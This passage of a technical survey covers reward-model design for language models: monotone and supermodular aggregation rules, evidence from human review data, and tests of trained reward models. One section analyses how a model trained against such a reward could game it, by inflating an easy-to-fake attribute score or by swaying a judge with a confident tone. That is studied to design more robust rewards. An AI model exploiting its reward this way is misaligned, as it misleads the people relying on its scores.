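A single number Iⱼₗ = bⱼₗ − cⱼₗ measures the interaction of each pair. The minimum of two scores is their average minus half the gap between them, and the maximum is their average plus half the gap. Substituting these gives

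C(u) = Σ φⱼuⱼ − ½ Σ Iⱼₗ·|uⱼ − uₗ|,

where φⱼ is aⱼ plus half of every b and c that involves attribute j. A positive interaction therefore lowers the reward for uneven scores, and a negative one raises it. In the simplest form of the rule, a positive interaction adds I times the minimum, and a negative one adds |I| times the maximum. The table shows the reward for two equally important attributes.

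| Scores | I = +0.6 | I = 0 | I = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Setting every c to zero makes the rule supermodular and leaves 55 weights for ten attributes. The rule is then also concave, whereas a ReLU network with non-negative weights is supermodular and convex, so two models that both guarantee supermodularity can score balanced responses in opposite ways.

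### Penalties instead of guarantees

Developers who are less sure that a property holds can encourage it with a penalty. Weissteiner and colleagues suggest adding the total size of all negative weights to the loss, which lets a network depart from monotonicity if the data strongly support doing so.

In the example of the user who found a second safety warning tedious, that single comparison gave warnings a weight of −0.40 with no constraint and zero with a strict one. Adding a penalty to the loss of 0.25 times the size of any negative weight gives −0.20, and a penalty of 0.5 times its size gives zero. With ten such comparisons in the data, however, the weight falls to −1.43 even under the larger penalty. The penalty acts like a limited amount of evidence that warnings are good, so enough real comparisons can outweigh it.

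Penalising negative weights is also imprecise, because a network with several layers can contain negative weights and still be monotone if two in succession cancel. Developers could instead penalise negative slopes or negative second differences at sampled points, but the property might then fail between those points. Weissteiner and colleagues describe another method that retrains a network under increasing penalties until a separate check proves it monotone. They object that the repeated training and checking take a lot of computation.

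### Accuracy with small and large samples

The most detailed comparison comes from simulated auctions of radio spectrum. Weissteiner and colleagues trained their monotone networks and ordinary ReLU networks on the values that a bidder placed on some bundles of licences, then tested the networks' predictions for other bundles. They tuned the settings of both kinds of network and averaged the results over 30 auctions. The table gives R² on the held-out bundles for four of the eleven types of bidder, with the monotone network first and the number of training bundles in brackets. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

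| Auction and bidder | Licences | Smallest sample | Middle sample | Largest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy, regional | 18 | 0.62, 0.50 (10) | 0.94, 0.88 (20) | 0.997, 0.988 (50) |
| Local synergy, national | 18 | 0.25, 0.14 (10) | 0.62, 0.20 (50) | 0.68, 0.40 (100) |
| Single region, national | 29 | 0.39, 0.34 (10) | 0.99, 0.83 (50) | 1.00, 0.91 (100) |
| Multiple regions, regional | 98 | 0.04, −0.05 (10) | 0.83, 0.45 (100) | 0.92, 0.85 (300) |

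The monotone network had the higher R² in 32 of the 33 combinations of bidder type and sample size. In three of these four rows, its advantage was greatest with the middle sample rather than the smallest. With ten examples and 98 licences, neither network learned much, so requiring that more licences never be worse made little difference. With the largest samples, the ordinary network had partly caught up.

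Best-of-N selection depends on ranking, which the researchers measured with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The monotone network ranked bundles better in 31 of the 33 combinations. Both exceptions involved national bidders with only ten training bundles.

These results support the constraint in a setting where it is very plausible, since a bidder can ignore an unwanted licence. They don't completely isolate its effect, because the monotone networks also used a different activation and had to give an empty bundle a value of zero.

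The better predictions also led to better auctions. With 100 questions per bidder, auctions using monotone networks lost 0.7% of the achievable value in the local-synergy setting, against 2.9% with ordinary networks. The losses were 0.2% against 1.1% with a single region, 8.2% against 9.1% with multiple regions, and zero for both in the global-synergy setting. The auctions test optimisation against a learned model, because the software searched for the allocation with the highest predicted value. But it then collected bidders' true values for the bundles it had found and retrained the networks on them, a correction that a language model trained against a fixed reward model doesn't get.

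### Learning from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of stated values. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025) studied this case in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, using six simulated design problems, including vehicle safety and car cabin design. A simulated decision maker compared pairs of designs by their measured outcomes, with some random error. The model was an ensemble of eight small networks with positive weights. The table compares its accuracy on new pairs with that of a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model without the monotonicity constraint.

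| Problem | Comparisons | Gaussian process | Monotone ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 10 | 90% | 92% |
| VLMOP3 | 10 | 86% | 92% |
| ZDT1 | 20 | 92% | 96% |
| Vehicle safety | 20 | 82% | 86% |
| OSY | 20 | 82% | 88% |
| Car cabin | 20 | 84% | 96% |

The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence because each figure appears to come from only 50 test pairs, so a single pair would change it by two percentage points. The models also differ in more than monotonicity, so the table doesn't show how much of any difference comes from monotonicity. When Wang and colleagues removed the constraint from the ensemble, the best design it found was further from the optimum, but still closer than the best design found with the Gaussian process. They didn't measure how removing the constraint affected accuracy on comparisons.

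The constraint seemed especially useful when answers were unreliable. In one vehicle-safety test, the errors were so large that the comparisons were close to random. The Gaussian process did much worse than before, while the monotone ensemble remained reasonably effective. A simpler constrained model, a linear one with positive weights, did slightly better than the ensemble when the true utility was a weighted sum, but worse on the other five problems.

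All six true utilities are supermodular, although Wang and colleagues don't classify them this way. Three are sums of separate functions, and the other three are products or include an exponential product that makes outcomes complements. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when attributes are substitutes.

The choice of activation also affects whether the ensemble is monotone and which utilities it can fit. Wang and colleagues mainly used Swish, z · sigmoid(z), which decreases slightly for z below about −1.28, so positive weights alone don't make the network monotone. They also tried Leaky ReLU and found that it did not reproduce a utility with two peaks along a line of trade-offs well. They suggested that the network was too shallow, but adding layers would not help. Leaky ReLU is increasing and convex, so by the earlier argument a network with positive weights must be convex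 too, and a convex function can't have a peak in the middle of a line.

### Choquet layers over learned concepts

The inputs in the auction and design experiments were known exactly, but Kazmierczak and colleagues used scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. One layer of two-additive Choquet integrals combined the scores for concepts such as "train" and "surfboard" into eight intermediate values, and a second layer combined those into a score for each class.

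On a task with 80 concepts and six location types, the model with unrestricted weights classified 56.9% of images correctly. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one raised this to 64.9%, averaged over five runs. With this restriction, adding pairwise terms to a plain weighted sum left accuracy essentially unchanged, so the gain came from restricting the weights rather than from modelling interactions.

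Monotonicity may not explain all of that benefit, because the softmax that enforces the restriction also changes how the model learns. Kazmierczak and colleagues show that, for a single Choquet layer, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight's current size, so weights that become small early in training tend to stay small. This made their model simpler and easier to interpret, but it could be a problem in a reward model if an attribute such as safety rarely decides the early comparisons.

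The full model was more accurate than four other interpretable methods on two datasets and came second on the other two. On the easiest dataset, with three classes, it scored 95.1% against 96.7% for the best method. The model is limited because the absence of a concept can never raise a class's score. The lack of ears in a picture of a car can favour "car" only indirectly, by keeping the scores of competing classes low. Because a monotone reward model has no competing classes, its designers have to score each attribute so that higher is better.

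### How close these models come to language-model rewards

These experiments concern auctions, engineering designs and images, and none trains a language model against the fitted scorer. The closest is *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to help allocate university courses. A student describes their preferences in ordinary text, and the language model answers questions on the student's behalf about which of two schedules is better. Those answers train a monotone-value network to predict the student's value for any schedule.

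The language models agreed with the students' true preferences more than 71% of the time but were sometimes wrong, so Soumalias and colleagues used a loss designed for unreliable labels. In 100 runs, the extra comparisons reduced the network's average error from 46.1 to 30.7 and raised its rank correlation with the true values from 0.27 to 0.39. The value of the schedules students received rose by 19.3%. The network was monotone before and after the comparisons were added, so these figures measure the benefit of the comparisons, not of the constraint. The students were simulated, and another language model wrote their descriptions.

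In a language-model reward model, this constraint would fit most naturally in a final layer that combines separate attribute scores, like the metavoter in *Pragma-VL*. The largest auction sample had 300 bundles, while Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from 26 million comparisons. With that much data and ten attributes, an unconstrained final layer could probably learn the common combinations well. The constraint would matter more for rare combinations, which may become frequent once a language model is trained to increase the reward.

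### When the attribute scores are wrong

A guarantee about the final layer applies to the measured scores. If each score depends only on its own attribute and never falls as that attribute improves, monotonicity and supermodularity also hold for the true attributes. This is because rescaling each attribute separately doesn't reverse the order of two responses on that attribute.

Real scores often fail this condition. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's scores for hair, muzzle and tail rose and fell together, and that the tail score was high even for pictures that showed only a cat's face. A language model acting as judge could similarly give confident answers a higher score for accuracy. If training then makes the answers more confident and less accurate, the accuracy score rises. An unconstrained final layer might learn from comparisons that very high scores are suspicious and lower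 the reward, but a monotone layer can't lower the reward when a score rises.

The effect of a supermodular rule depends on which scores the model can inflate. One example is the Choquet rule with an interaction of +0.6, compared with a plain average of the two scores.

| Measured scores before | Inflated scores | Gain under the average | Gain under the Choquet rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.06 |
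| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The Choquet rule reduces the reward gained by inflating one of two equal scores. It gives no extra protection against a trick that inflates both, such as a confident tone that influences the judge on every attribute. It also increases the reward gained by inflating the lowest score, so it is most dangerous when the model's weakest attribute is also the easiest to fake.

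An explicit final layer makes it easier to remove an attribute that the model should not rely on. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a model to recognise types of bird in pictures where the background usually matched the type. They then set every weight involving a background concept to zero and rescaled the rest, without retraining. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 47% to 68%, though the 68% figure varied widely between runs. Reward designers could remove a compromised attribute in the same way. They would first have to discover which score the model was exploiting, and the removal would leave that attribute unmeasured.

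## Evidence on whether evaluators' own judgements have these properties

Requiring a reward model to be monotone or supermodular helps only if the judgements it must reproduce roughly have that property. One way to check this is to study people who score several criteria and also give an overall rating, as hotel guests do on travel websites and scientists do when reviewing conference papers.

### Monotonicity in hotel and paper reviews

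*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) models hotel reviews from Tripadvisor and paper reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. Tripadvisor guests give one to five stars for a hotel's value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality, and for the stay as a whole. ICLR reviewers score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and also give an overall rating, which in 2026 ran from 0 to 10 in steps of 2. The 2026 ICLR data contain 75,859 reviews of 19,494 papers.

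The method fits an overall rating for every combination of criterion scores, requiring only that the result is monotone. It minimises

average squared error + λ · average squared distance from a weighted sum,

where the weighted sum has non-negative weights and is part of the fit. With λ = 0, the function can be any monotone one, and a larger λ pulls it towards the weighted sum. Kitch and Shah try twenty values of λ and keep the one that best predicts a quarter of the training data, which they hold out for this purpose. For a combination that no reviewer gave, the method takes the midpoint of the range that monotonicity allows.

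With enough data, this method can learn any monotone function. The guaranteed error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N reviews and d criteria, so halving it takes 8 times as many reviews with three criteria and 64 times as many with six.

Kitch and Shah compared the method with non-negative least squares (the best weighted sum with no negative weights), a monotone neural network and monotone boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones). The table gives each method's squared error on new Tripadvisor reviews, minus the lowest error that any monotone function could achieve on them.

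| Reviews | Number | Weighted sum | Neural network | Boosted trees | Kitch and Shah's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2019 | 332,349 | 0.041 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| Business trips | 197,031 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Couples | 302,894 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Families | 371,185 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.011 |

The standard errors are 0.002 to 0.004, so the weighted sum is clearly worse, but the new method and the neural network are too close to tell apart. The gain in predicting individual ratings was only 8% to 12%, because guests who give the same six scores often rate the whole stay differently. For the 2019 reviews, total error fell from 0.245 to 0.217, and no monotone function could have brought it below about 0.204. On 3,850 evaluations of robot designs, scored for feasibility and novelty, the new method did no better than a weighted sum.

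None of this tests monotonicity, because all four methods assume it. Kitch and Shah's estimate of the noise also assumes it, so if guests gave lower ratings to hotels with better locations, the calculation would count that as noise. A direct test would be easy with the ICLR data, which have only 64 possible combinations of scores and an average of almost 1,200 reviews for each. Researchers could check whether the average overall rating for a combination ever falls as a criterion improves. Kitch and Shah report that forbidding negative weights in a weighted sum makes little difference in practice, which is weak evidence for monotonicity. Monotonicity is also plausible for these criteria, since reviewers have no reason to rate a paper lower for being sounder.

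### Attributes with an ideal level

Length, humour and speed are different, because people can want more of them up to a point and less beyond it. If a 150-word answer is better than both a 20-word answer and a 600-word one, no monotone function of word count can rank it first. The ideal level also depends on the prompt, since a joke that improves a birthday message would spoil a letter of condolence.

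The weight given to length also varies between people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people gave scores from 1 to 100 to responses from up to four language models to the same prompt. Their sample has 1,396 people and 29,347 responses. People whose written feedback asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. A smaller weight may still be positive, and an ideal length can't be identified from a single weight. But the finding suggests that one fixed reward for length would suit some users badly.

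Two early designs for controlling simulated robots and vehicles reward closeness to a target instead. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) first trained a model to estimate how strongly a clip of behaviour shows attributes such as step size or softness of movement. They then trained a reward model to prefer whichever of two clips had attribute strengths closer to a target in straight-line distance. A user changes the target by asking for more or less of an attribute. Across four tasks covering nine attributes, the main version reached 85% to 100% of 20 new targets per task, after an average of three to four rounds of feedback. A baseline that learned from ordinary comparisons needed an average of 85 to 162 comparisons when it succeeded, and on one task it reached only 5% of the targets. Both of Guan and colleagues' methods did worse near the extremes,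 such as very soft or very reckless movement.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea in *Uni-RLHF* to crowd workers' comparisons of a simulated walker's speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and resemblance to a human. When the researchers changed the targets every 200 steps, the walker's speed and height changed accordingly. Both experiments show that such a reward can be trained, but neither tests the assumption that people have ideal levels.

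The same repair works for a language model. Designers can replace the length ℓ with its closeness to a target t, such as −|ℓ − t|, and require the reward to be monotone in closeness. With a target of 150 words, answers of 20, 150 and 600 words have closeness scores of −130, 0 and −450. The target can vary by prompt, perhaps 10 words for a question about a country's capital and 150 for one about how a mortgage works. If being too short is worse than being too long, designers can score the shortfall and the excess as two attributes with different weights.

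If the reward is minus the straight-line distance to a target, closeness on one attribute complements closeness on another. Suppose each of two attributes is either on target or off by 1. The reward is −1.41 if both are off, −1 if one is off and 0 if neither is, so the second difference is +0.59. However, Yuan and colleagues' training labels record only which clip is nearer the target. Squared distance gives the same labels and is additive across attributes, so their data don't require complementarity.

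Once length is scored as closeness to a target, the monotonicity constraint no longer applies to length itself, and its effect depends on the target. If the target is 300 words and the reader wants 150, the constraint forces the reward to favour longer answers between those lengths, whatever the comparisons show. Learning a target for each user could also be difficult. People in PRISM differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate individual weights well. Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved the prediction of choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a stronger model fitted to everyone's ratings together.

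### Whether one strength makes another more valuable

The ICLR reviews suggest that the criteria are complements. In the function fitted to the 2026 data, raising one criterion by a point adds about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other criteria are at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they are at 3 or 4. The 2025 reviews gave similar results. The best value of λ for 2026 was zero, and a pure weighted sum predicted held-out ratings worse than any other setting.

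This is good evidence against a weighted sum, but reviewers could still be adding up the criteria and then converting the total to a rating with a convex function, which would produce the same pattern because the rating would rise faster for strong papers. Kitch and Shah's experiments compare a weighted sum with flexible monotone models and don't include this intermediate possibility. The figures of 0.4 and 1.2 are also averages, whereas supermodularity requires every second difference to be non-negative. Kitch and Shah list measuring complementarity as an open question.

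The analysis of the hotel data held all but one criterion at three stars and varied the remaining one. Each extra star generally added less than the one before, and going from four to five added essentially nothing. This could be because guests judge a stay by its worst aspect, so excellent service doesn't help much when everything else is at three stars. But the curve would also flatten if guests stopped caring about service beyond a certain level, which involves no interaction between criteria. Repeating the exercise with the other criteria at five stars would help distinguish these explanations.

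Language models can combine the same criteria differently from people. For papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, Kitch and Shah compared 27,857 human reviews with a similar number from each of two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Human ratings rose almost linearly with each criterion. GPT-4o's ratings showed diminishing returns when the other criteria were at 2 and increasing returns when they were at 3. GPT-4o was also more consistent, with an unexplained squared error of 0.32, against 1.25 for the human reviews, which came from many different people. A developer who uses a language model's overall rating as a reward may therefore get a consistent rule whose shape differs from human judgement.

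Adding interaction terms doesn't guarantee a good fit. Kitch and Shah consider models that rescale each criterion, include any products of the rescaled scores and apply an increasing function to the total. They prove that for some monotone rules, even the best such model has an error that more data cannot remove. They describe this error as comparable to random guessing "up to a constant factor". The constant in their proof is only about 0.00005, on a scale where the largest possible squared error is 1, so the proof doesn't show that the error is large enough to matter.

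A veto, a term from research on decisions with several criteria, is an extreme form of complementarity. It rules out an option that does badly enough on one criterion, however good the option is otherwise. Kitch and Shah cite interviews by Keswani and colleagues (2025) about who should receive a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Even if the participants had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. A threshold isn't necessarily a veto, either. For example, giving extra priority to every patient under 40 is a threshold rule with no interaction between attributes.

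### Ratings of language-model responses

For reward models, the most relevant evidence would come from people's ratings of language-model responses. To find out whether helpfulness is worth more in a correct answer, a researcher could collect a helpfulness score, a correctness score and an overall rating for each response. The researcher could then fit the pairwise model, which predicts the overall rating from a weighted sum of the two scores plus a multiple of their product. The sign of the product's coefficient would show whether the attributes are complements or substitutes on the rating scale. A researcher could do the same for helpfulness and harmlessness.

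Estimates of attributes' separate effects don't show whether one attribute's effect depends on another. For example, *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a coefficient of 1.04 for reasoning and nuance in predicting which response gets the highest score, so a one-unit increase in that attribute multiplies the odds of the highest score by about 2.8. Its models of the score itself add up effects on the score's logarithm. Those effects multiply on the original scale, so any two attributes that both raise the score are complements there by assumption. Chen and colleagues study twelve text features, including length and formatting, but none of their stated hypotheses is about whether the weight on one feature depends on another.

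Another limitation of PRISM is that participants rated individual attributes only for the response they liked best. A winning response that is weak on facts probably won because it was strong in some other way, so two attributes can be negatively correlated among winners even if they are unrelated across all responses. The winners also averaged 84 out of 100 for fluency and 82 for helpfulness, which leaves little data on how much participants value accuracy in a badly written or unhelpful answer.

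Participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also said how much each attribute had influenced their choice. The average was 82.5 for fluency, 79.3 for factuality and 62.1 for creativity. These figures can't replace an interaction term, because someone can consider two attributes very important whether they are complements or substitutes.

### How ratings can create or hide an interaction

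A rating scale with fixed ends can create an interaction by itself. Suppose good service and a good room each always add two stars to a guest's opinion of a hotel, and the scale runs from one to five. If the hotel deserves three stars without either, the guest's opinions are 3, 5, 5 and 7 (for neither, service only, room only and both). The guest records 3, 5, 5 and 5, so the second difference is −2 instead of 0. For a terrible hotel, the opinions might be −1, 1, 1 and 3. The guest then records 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the second difference is +2. A ceiling can also hide a real interaction. Opinions of 3, 4, 4 and 6 have a second difference of +1, but the recorded ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5 have a second difference of 0.

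Another problem is the halo effect, which Nisbett and Wilson (1977), as quoted in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), defined as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". For example, reviewers might first decide whether a paper impresses them, rate it 8 if it does and 4 if not, and then fill in two criterion scores. An impressed reviewer gives each criterion a high score 80% of the time, and an unimpressed one 20% of the time, independently. The criterion scores don't influence the overall rating, but the average rating still varies with them, as follows:

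| Share of reviewers impressed | Neither criterion high | One high | Both high | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.06 | 4.80 | 7.20 | +1.66 |
| 80% | 4.80 | 7.20 | 7.94 | −1.66 |

When few reviewers are impressed, the second high score appears to add about three times as much as the first, similar to the pattern in the ICLR data, but when most are impressed, the criteria look like substitutes. The reviews alone can't rule out that a halo produced the ICLR result, though this doesn't show that one did. Whether one did hardly matters for predicting ratings, but it matters in training, where a language model may learn to raise one criterion score without making the impression that normally goes with it.

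AI judges have a similar problem. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, took texts with the same human score on one criterion and split them in half by how much their other scores differed from that score. A judge that considers only that criterion should agree with people equally well on both halves. When three language models judged whether news summaries were consistent with their sources, their correlation with human scores differed by 0.12 to 0.22 between the halves. For a method that checks each factual claim separately, the difference was 0.05 to 0.06 and not statistically significant. The test treats human scores as correct, although people can show a halo effect too.

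Attributes can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to bias. In *Language Model Council* (2024), "more comprehensive" and "less verbose" had a correlation of −0.28 as reasons for preferring a response, so there are fewer examples of answers that are both. If a strong positive correlation makes two scores a and b nearly equal in most responses, their product is nearly a², and diminishing returns to one attribute can appear in a regression as an interaction between the two. Including squared terms helps only if the scores differ often enough.

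Having people judge each criterion in a separate task reduces the correlations between criteria but costs more, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text. A stronger design would edit one response into four versions, with neither, one or both of two attributes, much as researchers do when probing trained reward models. Each rater would see one version at random and give only an overall rating. The versions would be of middling quality to keep ratings away from the ends of the scale. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, estimating the second difference with a standard error of 2 points takes about 2,500 ratings, compared with about 625 for the average effect of a single attribute.

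## Tests of the properties in reward models already trained

Researchers can run the four-version experiment on a trained reward model as well as on people, and it costs much less. A neural reward model gives the same text essentially the same score every time, so researchers don't need thousands of ratings to average out disagreements. The structure of models such as Skywork-Reward-V2 doesn't guarantee that they are monotone or supermodular, so researchers can test for these properties directly by editing the text and recording the score.

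Such tests can reveal three different failures, which a reward model for recipes illustrates:

- The reward falls when a good attribute improves, for example when a recipe gains a missing oven temperature.
- The reward rises with an irrelevant attribute, such as bold type.
- The reward has the wrong interaction between two attributes. It might give separate credit for quantities and baking times, although a cook needs both.

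A model can have any of these failures without the others. For instance, a reward that rises with bold type is monotone in it. Testers also need to know what people want before they can call an interaction wrong, because a negative second difference is correct for attributes that people treat as substitutes.

### Changing one attribute

To test monotonicity, researchers edit responses to many prompts so that one attribute improves, hold everything else as fixed as they can, and record whether the reward rises or falls. The average change is not enough to establish monotonicity, which must hold for every response. The reward could rise by 0.5 on average and still fall in a fifth of cases. Even if the reward never falls in 300 independent edits, the true rate of falls could still be as high as 1%.

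It is hard to change one attribute of a response while holding everything else fixed. When Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to do this in *RATE*, it also corrected typos and tidied the text, which affected the reward. They therefore have GPT-4o rewrite each response twice. If a response y lacks the attribute, GPT-4o adds it to produce y₁, then removes it to produce y₂. They estimate the attribute's effect on the reward R as R(y₁) − R(y₂) rather than R(y₁) − R(y), because GPT-4o wrote both y₁ and y₂, so its habitual corrections cancel. If the response already has the attribute, GPT-4o removes it first and then puts it back.

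To check the double-rewrite method, the researchers added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after GPT-4o restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other estimates moved away from zero.

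Reber and colleagues then examined leading open reward models. Simply comparing responses with and without an attribute gave much larger effects for length and complexity than the double rewrite, and smaller effects for sentiment. The paper also prints randomly chosen texts with their scores from one of the models, ArmoRM. Most of these scores lie between 0.05 and 0.20. Averaging the printed scores gives the following estimates.

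| Attribute increased | Texts | Average gain, one rewrite | Average gain, two rewrites | Reward rose, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (answers to questions) | 8 | +0.019 | +0.002 | 5 of 8 |
| Complexity (assistant responses) | 10 | −0.001 | +0.006 | 7 of 10 |
| Positive sentiment (film reviews) | 8 | +0.004 | +0.007 | 5 of 8 |

These samples are too small to estimate the effects, but they do show how much the correction can matter. With one rewrite, the longer text scored higher in all eight cases, while none of the double-rewrite averages is distinguishable from zero.

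Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. NCSOFT had designed a reward model to remove several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. Using the double-rewrite estimate, Reber and colleagues found that length bias had fallen less than it seemed, and that the new model may have started to penalise complexity. The question of length is still open, though, because *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that five high-quality reward models still show biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Rewarding a longer response is also not a failure if the extra words add useful detail.

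RATE measures the average effect of one attribute, so it can detect a reward that responds to something irrelevant, or one that falls on average when helpfulness improves, but it cannot detect a wrong interaction between attributes. The proof that double rewriting gives the correct average even assumes that one kind of interaction is absent. It requires that GPT-4o's unrequested changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that the reward simply adds their effect to the attribute's effect. If a reward model responds more strongly to sentiment in well-written text, the second assumption fails, and the estimate gives the effect of sentiment in text that GPT-4o has polished.

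Double rewriting can also make an estimate worse when the first edit destroys information. One response about treatments for anxiety scored 0.164. GPT-4o made it less helpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make that version more helpful, GPT-4o could not recover the lost content and instead asked for more details, which scored 0.040. Comparing the two rewrites suggests that helpfulness slightly lowered the reward, although the original answer scored more than three times as much as either.

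### Changing the surface

Irrelevant attributes are easier to edit, and simple rules can make the edits instead of a language model. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) removes headings and bullet points, cuts repetition, and replaces confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. It discards an edited version if the overlap with the original wording is below 55% for ordinary text, 75% for code or 85% for mathematics. Edits to code and mathematics must also keep every number.

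DynaCF edits an irrelevant attribute of the preferred response in a pair, such as its bullet points, and measures how much the response's lead over the rejected one changes. Since the rejected response stays the same, this equals the change in the preferred response's score. DynaCF uses only the size of the change and whether the preference flips. If removing bullet points moves a score from 2.0 to 1.4 or to 2.6, the size is 0.6 either way. The measure therefore shows that a reward depends on an irrelevant attribute, but not whether that attribute raises or lowers it. It also doesn't test whether the reward rises with good attributes.

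During training, DynaCF gives less weight to pairs with high sensitivity, as little as a tenth of the normal weight. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which superficial cues are unreliable on the hard pairs.

| Base model | Training | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Bradley–Terry | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
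| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so the smaller model's accuracy on the hard pairs improved only from below chance to no better than chance. When the researchers measured sensitivity once, before training, and kept those weights throughout, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Sensitivity depends on the current state of the reward model, so a test result for one version may not hold after retraining.

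### Writing four versions

To test for supermodularity, researchers score four versions of a response to each prompt (neither attribute, A only, B only and both) and compute the second difference on the reward model's own scale. Bradley–Terry training determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt, but that constant cancels in the second difference, so researchers can average the second differences over prompts.

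Suppose A is a list of quantities and B is the oven temperature and baking time. A reward model gives these invented scores to six recipes:

| Recipe | Neither | Quantities only | Baking only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| Sponge cake | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 | +0.5 |
| Scones | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Brownies | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 | +0.9 |
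| Apple pie | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| Flapjacks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | +0.5 |

All 24 single improvements, four for each of the six recipes, raise the reward, so there is no sign of a monotonicity failure. The average second difference is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.39, which gives a standard error of 0.39/√6 = 0.16. The 95% confidence interval is 0.40 ± 2.57 × 0.16, or −0.01 to 0.81, which just includes zero. Sixty recipes with the same average and spread would give an interval of 0.30 to 0.50, which would be good evidence that the two attributes are complements on average. If many of the sixty were variations on one recipe, they would not be independent and the true interval would be wider.

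A positive average does not establish supermodularity, since a single negative value, such as the −0.2 for scones, rules it out. That value could be a real exception or an accident of wording. To help distinguish the two, researchers paraphrase each version several times, keeping the information the same, and measure how much the score varies. If wording alone gives scores a standard deviation of 0.15, it gives the second difference, which combines four scores, a standard deviation of 0.30. The −0.2 would then be very weak evidence of a real exception. Averaging nine paraphrases of each version would reduce the 0.30 to 0.10.

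Another control is to reverse the edits for a random half of the prompts. The editor adds information to the bare recipe for one half and deletes information from the full recipe for the other. The average second difference should be about the same in both halves. If it isn't, the editing process is changing something besides the two attributes.

Tests should control for length separately, because the version with both attributes is usually the longest. According to work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the reward from an uncorrected model rises with length but levels off after about 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Suppose a reward model responds only to length, and the first addition raises the score by 0.5 but the second by only 0.1. The four scores are then 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the second difference is −0.4, even though neither attribute affects the score. Researchers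 can estimate this effect by adding two irrelevant sentences of the same lengths in the same four combinations, and then subtract the resulting second difference from the original one. Statistical adjustment takes less work. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses a regression to estimate how a reward model would compare two texts of equal length.

When the reward comes from a language model that compares two responses, the order in which they are presented can also affect the reward. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) presents pairs in both orders and includes pairs of cloned responses, for which any preference must come from something other than quality. The edits also need checking. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two language models grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changes the target attribute and leaves the rest unchanged. One of the graders, GPT-5-mini,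 also wrote the rewrites, so the check is only partly independent.

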